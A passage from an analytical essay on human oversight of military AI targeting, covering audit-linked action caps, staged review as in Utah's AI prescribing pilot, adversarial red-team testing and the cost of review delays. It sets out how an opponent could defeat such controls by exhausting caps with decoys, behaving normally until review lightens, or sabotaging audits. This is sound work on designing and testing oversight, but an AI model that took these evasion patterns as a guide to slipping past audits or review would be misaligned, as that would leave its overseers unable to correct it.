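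An enemy who knows the cap can use it up with decoys and then send the real attack. Low caps are therefore risky in air defence. Russia launched about 650 drones on one night in December 2025, and a system limited to 100 shots would have stopped early in the attack. A higher cap makes sense for cheap interceptors in airspace with no friendly or civilian aircraft, but it could be deadly where such aircraft are flying, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

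Designers can also make the cap depend on audit results. Suppose it starts at 10 acts, doubles after each clean audit, and returns to 10 after a bad one. After eight clean audits it would be 2,560, so an enemy who had stayed quiet could do a lot of damage before the next audit. Germany's radar jamming before the escape from Brest worked on the same principle. A ceiling of 40 acts would limit the damage however long the enemy waited.

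The enemy may also want the system to fail its audits. By planting a few crude decoys for auditors to find, it could get the system's authority reduced just before an attack. Even under the tightest limit on that authority, the force must still be able to defend itself, perhaps with more people on duty.

In *Military AI*, Oktenli proposes a related design that automatically reduces a machine's authority when calibrated confidence falls too low or the situation moves outside the conditions in which developers validated the system. He also wants every score to come with a description of those conditions, because 87% on a familiar kind of case looks the same on a screen as 87% on an entirely new one. Procurement officials could write both requirements into a contract and check them. The design would help in a sandstorm or an unfamiliar country. But a good decoy looks familiar and raises the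 score, so it would trigger neither condition. Audit results are a better trigger against decoys because they depend on whether the machine was right.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A civilian pilot program in Utah bases the amount of review on the number of patients. The program began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an October 2026 article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the stages of review.

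| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

None of these stages depends on the AI's confidence. The AI can also choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a mistake.

By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, if the physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the error rate would probably be below 3%. After 500 cases without an error, it would probably be below 0.6%. This is reasonable evidence if later patients resemble earlier ones. A few patients may lie to get a particular cream, but no organised opponent is waiting until after the first 500 cases to start deceiving the system.

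In war, an opponent could behave normally for the first 500 cases and start deceiving when the reviews became lighter. An army that copied Utah's stages would therefore need to keep the later samples random and return to full approval when the enemy, the region or the model changed. It would also need to keep requiring approval before lethal acts.

### Testing with people who try to win

An adaptive test gives a team of attackers full knowledge of the system and lets them change their methods after each failure. Testing the whole system shows more than testing the classifier alone, because the attackers might build a decoy that passes the gate, flood the reviewers so that they miss the decoy, or use up an action cap.

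The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 calls for weapons that work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries. The UN drafts were less specific. The GGE on LAWS asked for realistic simulations in December 2025, and the ICRC describes the July 2026 draft as including tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". Tests could fit that description by varying the weather and terrain, without anyone trying to deceive the weapon.

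A useful test would record how many decoys the system acted on, how many real targets it missed, how many hours reviewers worked, and how much time and money the attackers needed for their first success. Suppose a team fools a system in two days with $5,000 of plywood. After the developers add an infrared check, the team needs three weeks and $80,000. The team can still fool the system, but the developers now know roughly how much time and money the check adds to an attack.

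One success proves that a weakness exists, but a run of failures only suggests that the team's methods rarely work. If a team makes 60 independent attempts and none works, the success rate of its methods is probably below 5%. That estimate may not apply to a foreign army, which may have better engineers, more time or a trick it has never used.

Developers can also tune a system to the test. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly adjusting a model for one setting can make it worse in others, including some it was trained on. If the same attackers return each year with the same ideas, better results may only show that developers have learned those ideas. A new team with no access to earlier results would help distinguish real improvement from this kind of tuning.

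After a system enters service, armies can continue the test by putting out their own decoys. They know what those objects are, which avoids the main difficulty of audits. If the gate accepts 12 of 20 planted decoys, the designers know they have a problem even if nobody can verify the enemy's vehicles. The figure measures resistance only to the kinds of decoy the army built.

### The cost of slower decisions

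All extra review takes time, and a slower side may lose. The article in The Cipher Brief argues that if adversaries let machines act without approval, a human check becomes a disadvantage as well as a safeguard. Its clearest evidence is from cybersecurity, where the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack fell below one month in 2025 and below one day in 2026, according to an industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock. A defender who takes a week to approve a repair will often be too late.

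The article is more cautious about lethal force. It calls rubber-stamping the worst of both options because the approval slows the system without making it safer. It recommends either slowing the system or narrowing its tasks so that reviewers have enough time, or admitting that the machine is deciding and designing the controls accordingly. It also separates reversible acts from irreversible ones, so its argument for speed is compatible with choosing what people review according to the consequences.

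Delay has a measurable cost when targets move. Suppose launchers stay in place for 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. A delay of *t* minutes then loses this share of them:

1 − e^(−*t*/30)

Two minutes of review loses 6% of the launchers, and ten minutes loses 28%.

Whether the delay is worth it depends partly on how many missiles the army has. Suppose every missile hits, and the enemy has 50 launchers and 150 decoys that look the same on video. The army can strike each object immediately, or spend ten minutes on an infrared check that exposes 80% of the decoys and never rejects a real launcher.

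| | Immediate strikes | Ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers still there | 50 | 36 |
| Decoys that still look real | 150 | 30 |
| Launchers hit with 200 missiles | 50 | 36 |
| Launchers hit with 60 missiles | 15 | 33 |

The army destroys more launchers by firing at everything when it has plenty of missiles, but with 60 it destroys more than twice as many by waiting. Firing early may also reveal the army's own positions, as happened to the Blue force in the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe.

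Skipping the check is easier to justify if the launchers are about to fire at a city, because the 14 that escape during the check could kill many people. It is harder to justify if some of the 200 objects are civilian trucks. Commanders can decide before the battle, when they have time to think, which of these situations justify skipping the check.
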